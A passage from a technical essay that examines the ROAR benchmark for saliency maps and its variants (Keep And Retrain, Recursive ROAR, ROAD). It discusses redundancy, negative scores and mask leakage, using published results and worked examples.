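| **No pixels removed** | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| **Random** | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| **Edge filter** | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| **Gradient** | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| **Integrated Gradients** | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
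| **Guided Backpropagation** | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| **SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradient** | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| **VarGrad, from gradient** | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

All three base methods did worse than both the random ranking and the edge filter. On Birdsnap, a network trained without the 90 percent of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest was only about six points less accurate than one trained on whole photographs. Without retraining, these methods had seemed to work, because accuracy fell quickly when their top-ranked pixels were removed.

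Hooker and colleagues write that the base methods did worse than the random ranking at every removal level. In their own results, however, Guided Backpropagation did better than random by 0.4 to 1.6 points on all three collections when they removed only 10 percent of the pixels. From 30 percent upwards, it did worse than random every time.

The three base methods were also close to one another. At 90 percent removal, the gap between the best and the worst was 3.62 points on ImageNet, 4.22 on Birdsnap and 5.17 on Food 101. Their order also varied by dataset, with Guided Backpropagation the worst of the three on ImageNet and the best on Food 101. ROAR therefore favours none of the three and offers little help in choosing among them.

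Classic SmoothGrad mostly made saliency maps worse, even though it computes 15 maps instead of one. On Birdsnap, with 90 percent of pixels removed, smoothing the gradient raised the retrained accuracy from 56.08 to 65.02 percent, almost as high as on unmodified photographs. Smoothing did help Guided Backpropagation, lowering the accuracy from 59.76 to 47.71 percent, but that was still worse than removing pixels at random.

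SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did better. Removing the 90 percent of pixels they ranked highest left the new ImageNet networks with only about 10 percent accuracy. The improvement held for all three base methods on all three datasets. The gradient was the best base method on ImageNet and Food 101, and Guided Backpropagation was best on Birdsnap, where accuracy fell to 5.2 percent.

Squaring explains only part of the improvement. When Hooker and colleagues squared a single map without averaging, the base methods went from slightly worse than random to slightly better. Squaring moves strongly negative pixels from the bottom of the ranking to near the top, and they suggest that a negative score may matter as much as a positive one. But squaring alone gained only a few points in most cases, while squaring and averaging together gained more than 50 on ImageNet. Hooker and colleagues noticed that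 SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels, but they left the cause to future work.

### Keeping the top pixels instead

In the reverse test, **Keep And Retrain (KAR)**, the top pixels stay and the mean colour replaces the rest. A good method should now keep accuracy high. Hooker and colleagues mention KAR only briefly, in their supplement, but its results are worth setting beside those of ROAR. Keeping the top 10 percent leaves the first tenth of the ranking, and removing the top 90 percent leaves the last tenth. Both tests therefore give the network the same number of pixels, from opposite ends of the ranking. These are the accuracies on Birdsnap:

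| Ranking | Only the top tenth left (KAR) | Only the bottom tenth left (ROAR) |
|---|---|---|
| **Random** | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| **Gradient** | 57.51 | 56.08 |
| **Integrated Gradients** | 62.64 | 60.30 |
| **Guided Backpropagation** | 62.59 | 59.76 |
| **SmoothGrad, from gradient** | 64.64 | 65.02 |
| **SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradient** | 55.32 | 12.40 |

On KAR, every base method beats the random ranking by at least 20 points. The pixels Integrated Gradients ranks highest are informative (left column), but the ones it ranks lowest are almost as informative (right column). For classic SmoothGrad, the lowest-ranked pixels are slightly more informative than the highest-ranked ones. Only SmoothGrad-Squared has a bottom tenth that contains little information, and its top tenth is less informative than those of the base methods.

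Hooker and colleagues conclude that KAR discriminates poorly between methods because their scores are too close together. With 10 percent of the pixels kept, the scores on Birdsnap ranged from about 48 to 65 percent, excluding the controls. Under ROAR, with 90 percent removed, they ranged from about 5 to 65 percent. The wider range is a reason to expect clearer rankings from ROAR, but not more correct ones.

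### What followed

Hooker (2018), in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, had already reported that several methods did worse than random, and the full paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2019. The full paper gives less weight to the base methods' poor results than to the good results of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues call important progress. They add that the findings matter most in sensitive fields, where people need explanations to be accurate. By accuracy they mean doing well on ROAR. They support this measure of accuracy with an experiment on artificial data and an argument for retraining, both of which need closer examination than the results.

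Khakzar and colleagues used ROAR in 2019 to promote a new method. They tested eight saliency methods at five removal levels, with three training runs for each combination. This required 120 rounds of training, so they left out ImageNet and used Birdsnap and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images. The gradient and Integrated Gradients again did badly. Grad-CAM, which the original study hadn't included, did very well. Khakzar and colleagues think this is because its smooth blobs cover an object completely, while a grainy map leaves parts of it visible between the deleted pixels.

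DFKI's online catalogue of metrics describes ROAR as the most famous test of its type. The catalogue also lists two related variants and seven papers that use the opposite approach, training a new model on only the features that an explanation marks as important. In 2025, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues) still described ROAR as the standard protocol for tests with retraining. None of these sources counts the papers that have used ROAR, but researchers often present newer tests as corrections to it.

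Cai and colleagues also repeated the main result on three smaller datasets, using a different type of network for each. After they removed 90 percent of the pixels, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random. The order of the three varied, with Integrated Gradients first on one dataset and last on another. When they kept the top pixels instead, Integrated Gradients came first every time. They take this as a sign that keeping is the sounder test, partly because theory had led them to expect Integrated Gradients to win. That is a weak argument, since a benchmark is meant to test such expectations.

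They have a stronger case on computation. ROAR needs maps for the entire training set and many full training runs, which is impractical for a large network. Their least computationally demanding alternative freezes all but the last layer of the original network and trains that layer on a tenth of the altered images for a tenth of the usual time. By their estimate, this is 100 times faster than full retraining. It also leaves most of the network that produced the maps unchanged, whereas ROAR retrains all of it. Nauta and colleagues had already argued that retraining in general deals with the unfamiliar inputs, but that the test then no longer measures whether a map is correct for the original model.

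## Does ROAR measure the model or the data?

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the ROAR paper by Hooker and colleagues, Reviewer 2 called the idea "simple, original, and clever" but asked what ROAR measures. People use saliency maps to learn how a particular model makes its decisions. ROAR scores the maps by training new models, so in this reviewer's view it doesn't test whether a map is faithful to the original model.

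The reviewer gave the example of a network that classifies handwritten digits using only decoy pixels in the corner of each image. A faithful map of this network highlights only the corner. Would ROAR score this map worse than one that also highlights the digit?

Reviewer 1 wanted the paper by Hooker and colleagues accepted, and read it as treating information as important if a classifier can use it to predict the correct label, which is data relevance. But this reviewer also noted a lack of consensus about what methods like ROAR should do, and partly for that reason didn't mind that the paper used ROAR without really evaluating it. Reviewer 3 was unhappy that ROAR hardly separated most saliency methods, and suspected that it might favour coarse maps over fine ones. After a discussion described in its decision as extensive and controversial, the conference accepted the paper but called for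 significant changes to the exposition.

### A defence in three cases

Hooker and colleagues do have an answer to the objection that ROAR changes the model. They consider what can happen when someone removes the top-ranked inputs and retrains:

1. Accuracy drops. The removed inputs were then very likely informative to the original model, so the map was good.
2. Accuracy doesn't drop, because the original model had no use for those inputs. The map was then wrong and deserves its poor score.
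3. Accuracy doesn't drop, because other inputs carry the same information. A poor score then doesn't show that the map was wrong.

We can check this by hand in the watermark example, where the model uses only the watermark although the animal predicts the label just as well. We remove two of the three features by overwriting them with their averages, then train a new model on the result. We rank features by the size of their scores and break ties at random. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent, along with the accuracy in a fixed-model test, which removes one feature and keeps the original model. Lower is better in both tests.

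| Map | ROAR, two features removed | Original model, one feature removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Watermark only** | 75 | 50 |
| **Animal only** | 75 | 100 |
| **Both equally** | 50 | 75 |
| **Random order** | 83 | 83 |

Using the first map, which is true to the original model, ROAR removes the watermark from every photograph, the animal from half of them, and the background from the other half. The retrained model is always right when the animal is left and guesses when only the background is left, so its accuracy is 75 percent. Using the third map, ROAR removes both informative features, the watermark and the animal, from every photograph, so the retrained model always guesses. ROAR therefore gives its best score to the third map, which credits the animal even though the original model never used it.

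ROAR also can't distinguish the first map from the second, which is completely wrong about the model. If we swapped the watermark and the animal throughout the collection, the data would be the same. ROAR uses the original model only to produce the maps, so its scoring of those maps doesn't depend on which of the two features that model used. The fixed-model test does depend on this, and it identifies the watermark as the feature the model used.

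So the first case of the defence doesn't hold in general. Accuracy fell furthest for the map that marked both features, including one that was informative about the label but that the model didn't use.

Hooker and colleagues concede something close to this in their supplement, where they write that ROAR doesn't suit a decision stump, a model that decides on a single feature, when the features are redundant. A random ranking could then appear to beat the best possible one, unless the evaluator recomputes the map after each round of training. They consider ROAR valid for linear models and neural networks because every feature can contribute to the prediction in these models.

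This argument has some merit. If we trained a linear model on the watermark collection by gradient descent, starting with all weights at zero, the watermark and the animal would get equal weights because they always have the same value. The map that marks both would then be right about the model as well as the data. But a model doesn't necessarily use every feature available to it. In real photographs, a small, crisp watermark may be much easier for a network to learn than an animal in any pose. How much usable evidence a trained network ignores is an empirical question, but ROAR can't measure it because its results depend on the new networks.

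### What was the right answer in the artificial data?

Hooker and colleagues supported their defence with an experiment on artificial data, where they regarded the correct ranking as known. Each example has 16 features:

$$x=\frac{a z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

Here *z*, *η* and the 16 entries of *ε* are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution for each example. The vectors *a* and *d* have 16 entries each and stay the same for the whole dataset. The label is 1 if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Only the first four entries of *a* are non-zero, so Hooker and colleagues call the first four features informative and the other twelve uninformative.

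They fitted a linear model by least squares and compared different orders of removing features. The order they consider worst removes the twelve uninformative features first. Under this order, the original model's accuracy fell quickly even though all four informative features remained, while a retrained model kept its accuracy. They treat the quick fall as an error of the fixed-model test and the retrained result as correct.

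Hooker and colleagues don't write out the model's weights, but the calculation is short. The covariance matrix of the features is *dd*ᵀ + 0.01(*I* + *aa*ᵀ), and the covariance of the features with the label is proportional to *a*. Least squares multiplies the inverse of the first by the second, which gives

$$w\;\propto\;a-d\,\frac{d\cdot a}{|d|^2+0.01}$$

For the twelve uninformative features, *a* is zero, but the second term is zero only by coincidence. So the model uses all sixteen features. The twelve are suppressor variables, which the model uses to cancel the disturbance *η* in the other four.

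A version with three features shows how much this can matter. Let *a* = (2, 1, 0) and *d* = (1, 1, 1), so the third feature is uninformative. The weights are almost exactly (1, 0, −1). The model subtracts the third feature from the first and gives almost no weight to the second, which is informative. Its accuracy is about 80 percent. If we replace the third feature with its average and keep the model, accuracy falls to 56 percent, because the disturbance no longer cancels and is several times as strong as the signal. If we retrain, accuracy recovers to 70 percent, because the new model subtracts the second feature instead.

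The quick fall that Hooker and colleagues treat as an error therefore partly reflects the model, which did depend on the features they removed. They are still right that the order was poor, since it puts all twelve suppressors ahead of the features that contain the signal. But the experiment supports ROAR only if the correct answer is the list of features associated with the label. It tests ROAR against data relevance, so it can't show that ROAR measures model reasoning.

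Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark for a similar reason. They point out that a retrained model can find and use different parts of the input. They also doubt that it will learn to ignore the overwritten pixels, whose shape and position may themselves be informative. They conclude that ROAR can only assess how well a method maps the information in the data.

A good ROAR score is still some indirect evidence that a method has found features the model uses. If the original model is accurate, those features must carry information about the label, so removing them should usually lower the retrained model's accuracy somewhat. In the table above, the faithful map beats the random order, 75 to 83. But the score is poor evidence about which of two methods describes the model better. As DFKI notes in its catalogue of metrics, tests with retraining, such as ROAR, measure how informative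 a method's chosen features are on average, and don't assess the explanation of any one input.

### Recomputing the map as features disappear

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, also used the artificial data, taking the linear model's own weights as the saliency map. It is hard to think of a more faithful description of a linear model, yet ROAR scored it worse than a ranking that put the four informative features first. They attribute this to redundancy, since those four features all contain the same signal. The suppressors may also contribute, because a suppressor can have a larger weight than an informative feature.

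Text is often redundant. If a film review says that the movie is great and that the writer really liked it, a model may need only the word "great". A faithful map marks "great", but if we delete that word and retrain the model, it can still predict from "liked" that the review is positive. Madsen and colleagues therefore consider a ROAR result no better than random inconclusive, because the method may be unfaithful or the data may be redundant.

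Their remedy, Recursive ROAR, is one Hooker and colleagues had suggested for decision stumps. It masks the top tenth of the words, trains a new model, computes new maps from that model, and uses them to choose the next tenth to mask. The process then repeats, and words already masked stay masked. If the first model used "great" and the second has to use "liked", a faithful method will mark "great" in the first round and "liked" in the second. On the artificial data, Recursive ROAR with the linear weights gave the same curve as removing the four informative features first.

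To get one number from the curve, they compare it with the curve for randomly chosen words. If *p*(*r*) is the model's performance after masking a share *r* of the words by importance, and *b*(*r*) is the performance after masking the same share at random, then

$$\mathrm{RACU}=\frac{\int_0^1 \bigl(b(r)-p(r)\bigr)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \bigl(b(r)-b(1)\bigr)\,dr}$$

A method that does no better than random gets 0, and one that brings performance straight down to the level with every word masked gets 100 percent. Madsen and colleagues used eight datasets and two kinds of network, with five training runs each. One was an LSTM, which processes text a word at a time, with an attention layer. This layer gives each word a weight, and people often read those weights as a saliency map. The other was RoBERTa, a transformer. These are some of the scores in percent:

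| Dataset | Attention, LSTM | Gradient, LSTM | Integrated Gradients, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diabetes** (health records) | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| **IMDB** (film reviews) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| **SNLI** (sentence pairs) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| **bAbI-3** (artificial stories) | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

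No method was best for every model and dataset. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients did worse than random with the LSTM but was the best method with RoBERTa. Some of the figures are uncertain (the interval around −27.9 runs from about −77 to −10), but the large differences suggest that a ranking from one model and dataset is little help in predicting the ranking for another. Integrated Gradients also needed about 50 times as much computation as the gradient, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that the extra computation was rarely worthwhile.

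The recursion made the most difference on the Diabetes records, which average more than 2,000 words and contain a lot of repetition. On these records, the gradient looked no better than random with ordinary ROAR, but it was clearly better than random with Recursive ROAR for both networks.

This deals with redundancy only approximately, because a method that masks a tenth of the words at once does so before any new model has had to switch to the redundant ones. Madsen and colleagues tried masking one word at a time, which was practical only for the first ten. On bAbI-3, masking ten words chosen this way by the gradient lowered RoBERTa's performance to about 30 percent, whereas masking about 30 words in a single step left it at 65 percent. The step size therefore affects the score considerably, although they report that their general conclusions still held.

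Recursive ROAR requires saliency maps for the correct label, which a user normally doesn't know. Masking based on these maps can reveal the label. For example, if a method masks "bad" wherever it supports a negative verdict, any "bad" that remains points to a positive review. The Recursive ROAR paper also states that the method evaluates an architecture on a task, not a particular trained model, because it trains a new model at every step.

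On the watermark collection, Recursive ROAR no longer penalises a faithful method. The first round removes the watermark, so the next model has to use the animal. The new map marks the animal, and accuracy falls to 50 percent once that is removed too. But a method that always credits every feature associated with the label also ends at 50 percent, so the result doesn't show that only the faithful method was right about the original model.

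### Features with negative scores

Redundancy can explain why a faithful map gets little credit, but it doesn't so easily explain why the maps in the ROAR paper did worse than random. Cai and colleagues' 2025 explanation starts from a gap between what they call model knowledge and data information. They say ROAR tests whether a method identifies all the features relevant to the task. If a method did this perfectly, the features left after removal would have almost no mutual information with the label. But ordinary training doesn't make a network use every informative feature, so even a correct map can leave plenty of information behind. The network may be undertrained, the features may be redundant, or the map may give informative features negative scores.

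They call this last problem the Sign issue. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so it removes those with strongly negative scores last. But a feature with a negative score is still relevant. It counts against the predicted class, often because it is better evidence for another one.

Suppose a dataset has photographs of 100 zebras, 100 tigers and 100 horses, with stripes visible on all the zebras and 80 of the tigers. Stripes are better evidence for "zebra" than for "tiger", so suppose also that the saliency maps give them positive scores in the zebra photographs and negative scores in the tiger photographs. ROAR then deletes the stripes from the zebras and leaves them on the tigers. An animal with visible stripes was a tiger 44 percent of the time in the original photographs, and is always a tiger in the altered ones. The mutual information between stripes and "tiger"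 has risen from 0.06 bits to 0.60, and the retrained network will use the stripes to recognize tigers.

Cai and colleagues prove that such an increase can occur. Their proof assumes that the other class loses the shared feature completely and that the feature is more common than the class itself, so it does not show that the increase always occurs.

The watermark collection has the same problem. A photograph without a watermark gets a lower output than average, so its watermark feature has a score of −0.5. The earlier table ignored the sign. If we rank by signed scores, ROAR hides the corner in every photograph with a watermark and leaves it visible in every photograph without one. The new model can then label everything correctly by checking whether the corner is hidden. Accuracy after removing two features is 100 percent, compared with 83 percent for a random order, so ROAR ranks a perfectly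 faithful map below a random one.

Cai and colleagues add that a feature can get a negative score even when it supports the right class. Suppose a husky's ears add 1 to the husky logit and 3 to the shih-tzu logit. The ears support "husky" but lower its probability, because softmax probabilities depend on the logits of all the classes. Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor. Its score is negative if the map is computed from the probability and positive if the map is computed from the logit. This can't account for the original ROAR results, because Hooker and colleagues computed their maps from the logits. Other features can still lower the logit, so the Sign issue itself may apply.

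The simplest correction is to rank features by the size of their scores and ignore the sign, which Cai and colleagues call |ROAR|. Hooker and colleagues had in effect already tried this by squaring single maps, which moved the base methods from slightly worse than random to slightly better. The largest improvement they mention was for Guided Backpropagation, where squaring lowered the retrained accuracy by about 8 points. Using signed scores may well explain why the base methods fell below random, but it doesn't explain why SmoothGrad-Squared, which also averages over noisy copies, did so much better than squaring alone.

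### Keep the features instead?

|ROAR| still penalises a faithful map when the data are redundant. Cai and colleagues prefer the reverse test, Keep And Retrain, in which a method needs only to find features that are sufficient for the label and doesn't have to find all the informative ones.

Hooker and colleagues had judged that this test was poor at distinguishing between methods. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR seemed better at it only because the comparison mixed two kinds of map. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad produce no negative scores, so the Sign issue can affect only the other methods. Much of ROAR's wide range would then come from the gap between the two groups.

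The original results support this. On Birdsnap, with 90 percent of pixels removed, the ROAR accuracies of the three base methods and their classic SmoothGrad versions range only from 48 to 65 percent, compared with 5 to 65 percent for all the methods. Keeping the top 10 percent of pixels instead gives these six methods a range of 53 to 65 percent, which is not much narrower. For the three base methods alone, the gap between best and worst is 5.1 points with keeping and 4.2 with ROAR.

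Cai and colleagues tested both directions on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (small photographs). In the table, "remove" gives the accuracy under ROAR with the top 90 percent of features removed (lower is better), and "keep" gives the accuracy with only the top 10 percent kept (higher is better).

| Ranking | MNIST, remove | MNIST, keep | CIFAR-10, remove | CIFAR-10, keep | STL-10, remove | STL-10, keep |
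|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random** | 78.6 | 78.6 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| **Gradient** | 88.9 | 94.4 | 74.1 | 72.6 | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| **SmoothGrad** | 89.3 | 97.3 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 65.9 | 62.7 |
| **Integrated Gradients** | 97.0 | 99.0 | 79.5 | 83.9 | 60.7 | 72.0 |

On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients leads SmoothGrad in the "keep" column by less than the variation between training runs. On MNIST, Integrated Gradients was the worst of the methods under ROAR and the best when its top pixels were kept, because the network could recognise nearly all the digits from either the method's top tenth of pixels or its bottom tenth.

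Keeping features means that a map no longer has to find everything. Cai and colleagues say that this shifts the focus towards the model's behaviour, but the shift is small. In the watermark collection, if we keep one feature and retrain, the map that marks only the watermark scores 100 percent, and so does the map that marks only the animal. The test no longer gives the faithful map a low score, but it scores the false map just as highly.

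### Retrain only the last layer

The test that Cai and colleagues recommend takes less compute than full retraining and comes closer to measuring the original model, because it freezes every layer except the last and retrains only that one. If the frozen layers of the watermark model carry no information about the animal, the retrained layer scores 50 percent, which is chance, with a map that keeps only the animal, and 100 percent with a map that keeps the watermark. This is the right result, but it depends on what the frozen layers contain. In a real network, they may compute a lot about the animal that the original last layer didn't use, and a retrained last layer could use it.

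Keeping only the top 10 percent of features according to Integrated Gradients gave 96.5 percent accuracy on MNIST, 31.6 on CIFAR-10 and 36.3 on STL-10, compared with 32.9, 19.1 and 15.3 for random pixels. Cai and colleagues pair this test with one that removes features by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, and also retrains only the last layer. Lower accuracy is better in this second test, and with 90 percent of features removed, Integrated Gradients scored 11.4, 19.7 and 13.2 percent. All three methods were slightly worse than random on CIFAR-10 at this level of removal, so correcting for sign doesn't always make them better than random.

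Retraining only the last layer also brings back some of the distribution shift that ROAR was designed to remove. With 90 percent of the pixels removed at random, Cai and colleagues' ImageNet ResNet-50 reached 13.0 percent accuracy with a new last layer, compared with 0.5 percent without retraining and 63.5 percent with full retraining in the original ROAR study. The two studies used different trained networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that retraining more of the network makes it better at handling altered photographs but less like the network whose saliency maps we want to check.

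The ImageNet comparison included more methods and again kept the top 10 percent of pixels. With the ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scored 24.7 percent and a version averaged over noise scored 35.6 percent. With Swin-T, a transformer, the noise-averaged version scored 42.9 percent, but plain Integrated Gradients scored only 9.9 percent, close to the 8.0 percent for random pixels.

Cai and colleagues attribute the failure of Integrated Gradients under their own test to properties of the method. The path from the baseline may spend too long in a flat region, or the effects of two features may cancel along it. Their example is the function (*x*₁ − *x*₂)², where a straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives both features a score of zero although each affects the output. Both explanations are plausible, and they also show maps for Swin-T with high scores on uninformative regions. When Integrated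 Gradients did badly under ROAR, however, they blamed the test. Either judgement may be correct, but the scores alone don't show whether the method or the test is at fault.

In an appendix, they suggest a more balanced way to use the two directions. For a good method, accuracy after keeping the top features should exceed accuracy after removing them. In the original Birdsnap results, the difference is 2.3 points for Integrated Gradients and 42.9 for SmoothGrad-Squared. This comparison favours SmoothGrad-Squared, which Hooker and colleagues recommended, whereas accuracy after keeping the top features would, on its own, rank it below all three base methods.

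### ROAR as a test of data relevance

Reviewer 2 also described what ROAR does well. Pixels are not independent, and if redundant information remains after removal, a retrained network can find and use it. That is a defect for someone asking what one network used, but someone who wants to know where the information about a label is needs it. For example, a biologist may be looking for every region of a scan that carries a trace of a disease. For this user, a map that marks one affected region and misses another should score poorly, even if the original network needed only the first.

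ROAR also measures information that features carry jointly. In the earlier example where the label is the product of two features, removing either one reduces a retrained model to guessing. ROAR also detects suppressors. When *x*₁ = *z* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*, removing *x*₂ lowers the best possible accuracy from 100 to 75 percent. A test of each feature's association with the label would miss both effects.

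This use of ROAR has firm support in one direction only. If a retrained network is accurate, the altered photographs must contain information about the label. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says how much. With *C* equally common classes and an error rate of *e*,

$$I(X;Y)\;\ge\;\log_2 C-h(e)-e\log_2(C-1)$$

where *h*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). It takes about 10 bits to identify one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The retrained networks reached 68.2 percent after Integrated Gradients chose the 90 percent of pixels to remove, so the altered photographs still carried at least 5.9 bits. For SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to the gradient, accuracy was 11.1 percent and the guaranteed minimum is 0.6 bits. But that is only a minimum. There may be much more information that a ResNet-50 failed to learn, and a different network might recover it.

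Anyone using ROAR to measure data relevance would therefore need to retrain several kinds of network and treat a low accuracy as provisional until every kind had failed to beat it. They would also need to rank features by the absolute value of their scores, so that features with large negative scores are removed too, and make sure that the networks learn from the remaining pixels and not from the pattern of removed ones. That last condition is hard to meet. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* reports that processing a saliency map in ways that can't add information about the model often improves its ROAR score.

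The choice of methods to test would also change. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM are meant to describe a particular network, so a poor score for data relevance is no criticism of them. Conditional Shapley values come closer to measuring data relevance, and so would a procedure that didn't use the original network. For example, the biologist could train a separate classifier on each region of the scan and see which regions predict the disease. With a few dozen regions, that might be simpler than computing saliency maps, but it would miss regions that are informative only in combination.

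## Can a saliency map score well on ROAR without reflecting the model?

Overwriting pixels in ROAR removes information from the image, but it also adds the outline of the overwritten region, which a retrained network can learn from. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) illustrates this risk with a task in which the label is the side of the image, left or right, where an object appears.

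A good saliency map highlights the object, so ROAR paints over the object in a flat colour. The flat patch is on the left whenever the object was, so a new network can label every image correctly just by finding the patch. Accuracy doesn't fall at all, and the good map gets the worst possible score. This is called **mask leakage** because the mask (the record of which pixels the test removed) reveals the class by its position.

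### What goes into a ROAR score

Rong and colleagues use mutual information to separate what a retrained network can learn from the pixels and from the mask. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask and *x′* the altered image. Then

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{outcome}}=\underbrace{I(x';C\mid M)}_{\text{feature information}}+\underbrace{I(M;C)}_{\text{mask information}}-\underbrace{I(M;C\mid x')}_{\text{mitigating term}}$$

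The outcome is how much information about the class is in the altered image. This limits the accuracy of any retrained network, so maps that make it small tend to score better on ROAR. Feature information is how much the altered image adds about the class once the mask is known, and mask information is how much information about the class is in the mask alone.

The mitigating term is how much information the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. If every removed pixel has the same flat colour, anyone can see the mask in the image, so the mask adds nothing and the term is zero. If the filling blends in, the mask still adds information, and the term cancels some or all of the mask information.

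In the left-or-right task, the class is worth one bit. These are the values, in bits, for a map that highlights the object:

| Filling | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigating term | Outcome | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat colour** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| **Indistinguishable from the background** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

With the second filling, the good map gets the good score it deserves.

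Feature information isn't quite the part that an evaluation should measure, though Rong and colleagues think it is. Suppose a bad map highlights one pixel in the top left corner when the object is on the left, and one in the top right corner when it is on the right. The object stays in full view, but the feature information is zero because the mask already reveals the class. The bad map would therefore be perfect if judged by feature information, although it should fail, as it would if judged by the outcome. Hiding the mask is a better remedy than trying to estimate the feature information.

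Leakage in ROAR mostly hurts the scores of good maps, because it keeps accuracy high and ROAR treats low accuracy as the sign of a good map. The reverse test removes the least relevant pixels first, or keeps only the top ones, and treats high accuracy as success, so leakage can give a worthless map a high score. Rong and colleagues describe a map that starts masking at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for the other. A retrained network can infer the class from the mask and reach the best possible score, although the map gives no useful information about which pixels matter. This is a serious drawback for Keep And Retrain, which avoids some of ROAR's trouble with redundancy.

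### How much do masks give away?

To measure leakage on real photographs, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on masks alone, without pixel values. They made the masks from CIFAR-10 photographs using eight methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, and the SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions of each. Accuracy reached almost 80 percent with masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, compared with about 85 percent for a network trained on the full photographs.

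They also trained a small network to detect the replaced pixels. When those pixels were filled with the mean colour, as in ROAR, the network made almost no mistakes, so the mitigating term must have been close to zero.

A mask that follows the outline of an aeroplane leaves a silhouette, which is good evidence for "aeroplane". But ROAR gives a saliency map a worse score when its mask provides that evidence.

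Leakage would also explain why the ranking of methods depends on which pixels are removed first. Rong and colleagues ranked the eight methods twice with retraining, once removing the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) and once the least relevant first (LeRF). The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01). Among the four versions of Integrated Gradients, the SmoothGrad version came last in MoRF and first in LeRF. An informative mask would produce this reversal because it raises accuracy in both tests, and high accuracy is a bad result in MoRF but a good one in LeRF.

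### ROAD

To address this, Rong and colleagues fill in the missing pixels less conspicuously. Their **noisy linear imputation** sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each horizontal or vertical neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one). Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. Exact averages could let a network recognise the filled pixels, so the method then adds a little random noise.

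The table shows how well the rankings of the eight methods agreed on CIFAR-10, where 1 would be the same order.

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| **MoRF and LeRF, retrained networks** | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| **MoRF and LeRF, original network** | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| **Retrained and original, MoRF** | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| **Retrained and original, LeRF** | 0.09 | 0.94 |

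With the new filling, retraining hardly changed the ranking, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step. They call the resulting test **ROAD**, for RemOve And Debias. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

The saving matters, but for anyone interested in model reasoning, it matters more that dropping retraining lets ROAD test the same network that produced the maps. In the watermark example, smoothing over the corner of the photograph would change the original model's predictions, while smoothing over the animal would not.

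Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is no longer necessary. Their CIFAR-10 figures support this for ranking saliency methods, but accuracy still differs a lot with and without retraining. When they replaced the half of the pixels that the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked highest, the original network got 45.6 percent of the photographs right and retrained networks got 67.5 percent. The original network may have struggled with the unfamiliar blurry patches, which would be distribution shift, or the retrained networks may have found clues that the original ignored, which would be a legitimate finding about the original model. ROAD doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

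Leakage may not have caused most of the disagreement between the two removal orders. Rong and colleagues tried a generative network as a third way of filling in the removed pixels, and it hid the mask even better than noisy linear imputation. If leakage were the main problem, agreement should have risen further, but it was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. They note that the network sometimes invents details, such as new markings on a dog, and this may have disturbed the rankings.

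The improvement didn't fully carry over to larger photographs either. On Food-101, the ROAD rankings from the two orders had a correlation of −0.03, compared with 0.32 when the original network was tested on images whose removed pixels were filled with the mean colour. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' scores were very close on this dataset, so small differences could reorder them. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding relevant ones. Agreement between two versions of a test is also only evidence that its results are consistent, and doesn't establish that it measures what it should.

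Researchers still use ROAD as a check against leakage. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applies it to three ImageNet classifiers. On two of them, the new method and a competing method differ by about 0.001 to 0.003 in the MoRF test, while the standard deviation between runs is up to 0.003. These differences are too small to establish which method is better.

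### Explainers that learn a code

The masks in these experiments revealed the class as a side effect, but some saliency methods learn to reveal it during training. L2X trains two networks together: a selector, which picks a few pixels from each image, and a predictor, which names the class from those pixels alone. The selector is meant to learn to pick the most informative pixels. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) limited the selector to one pixel per image on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, and the predictor was right 96.0 percent of the time.

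One pixel of a handwritten digit doesn't contain enough information to identify the digit. The selector had recognised the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel, and the predictor had learned to decode that choice.

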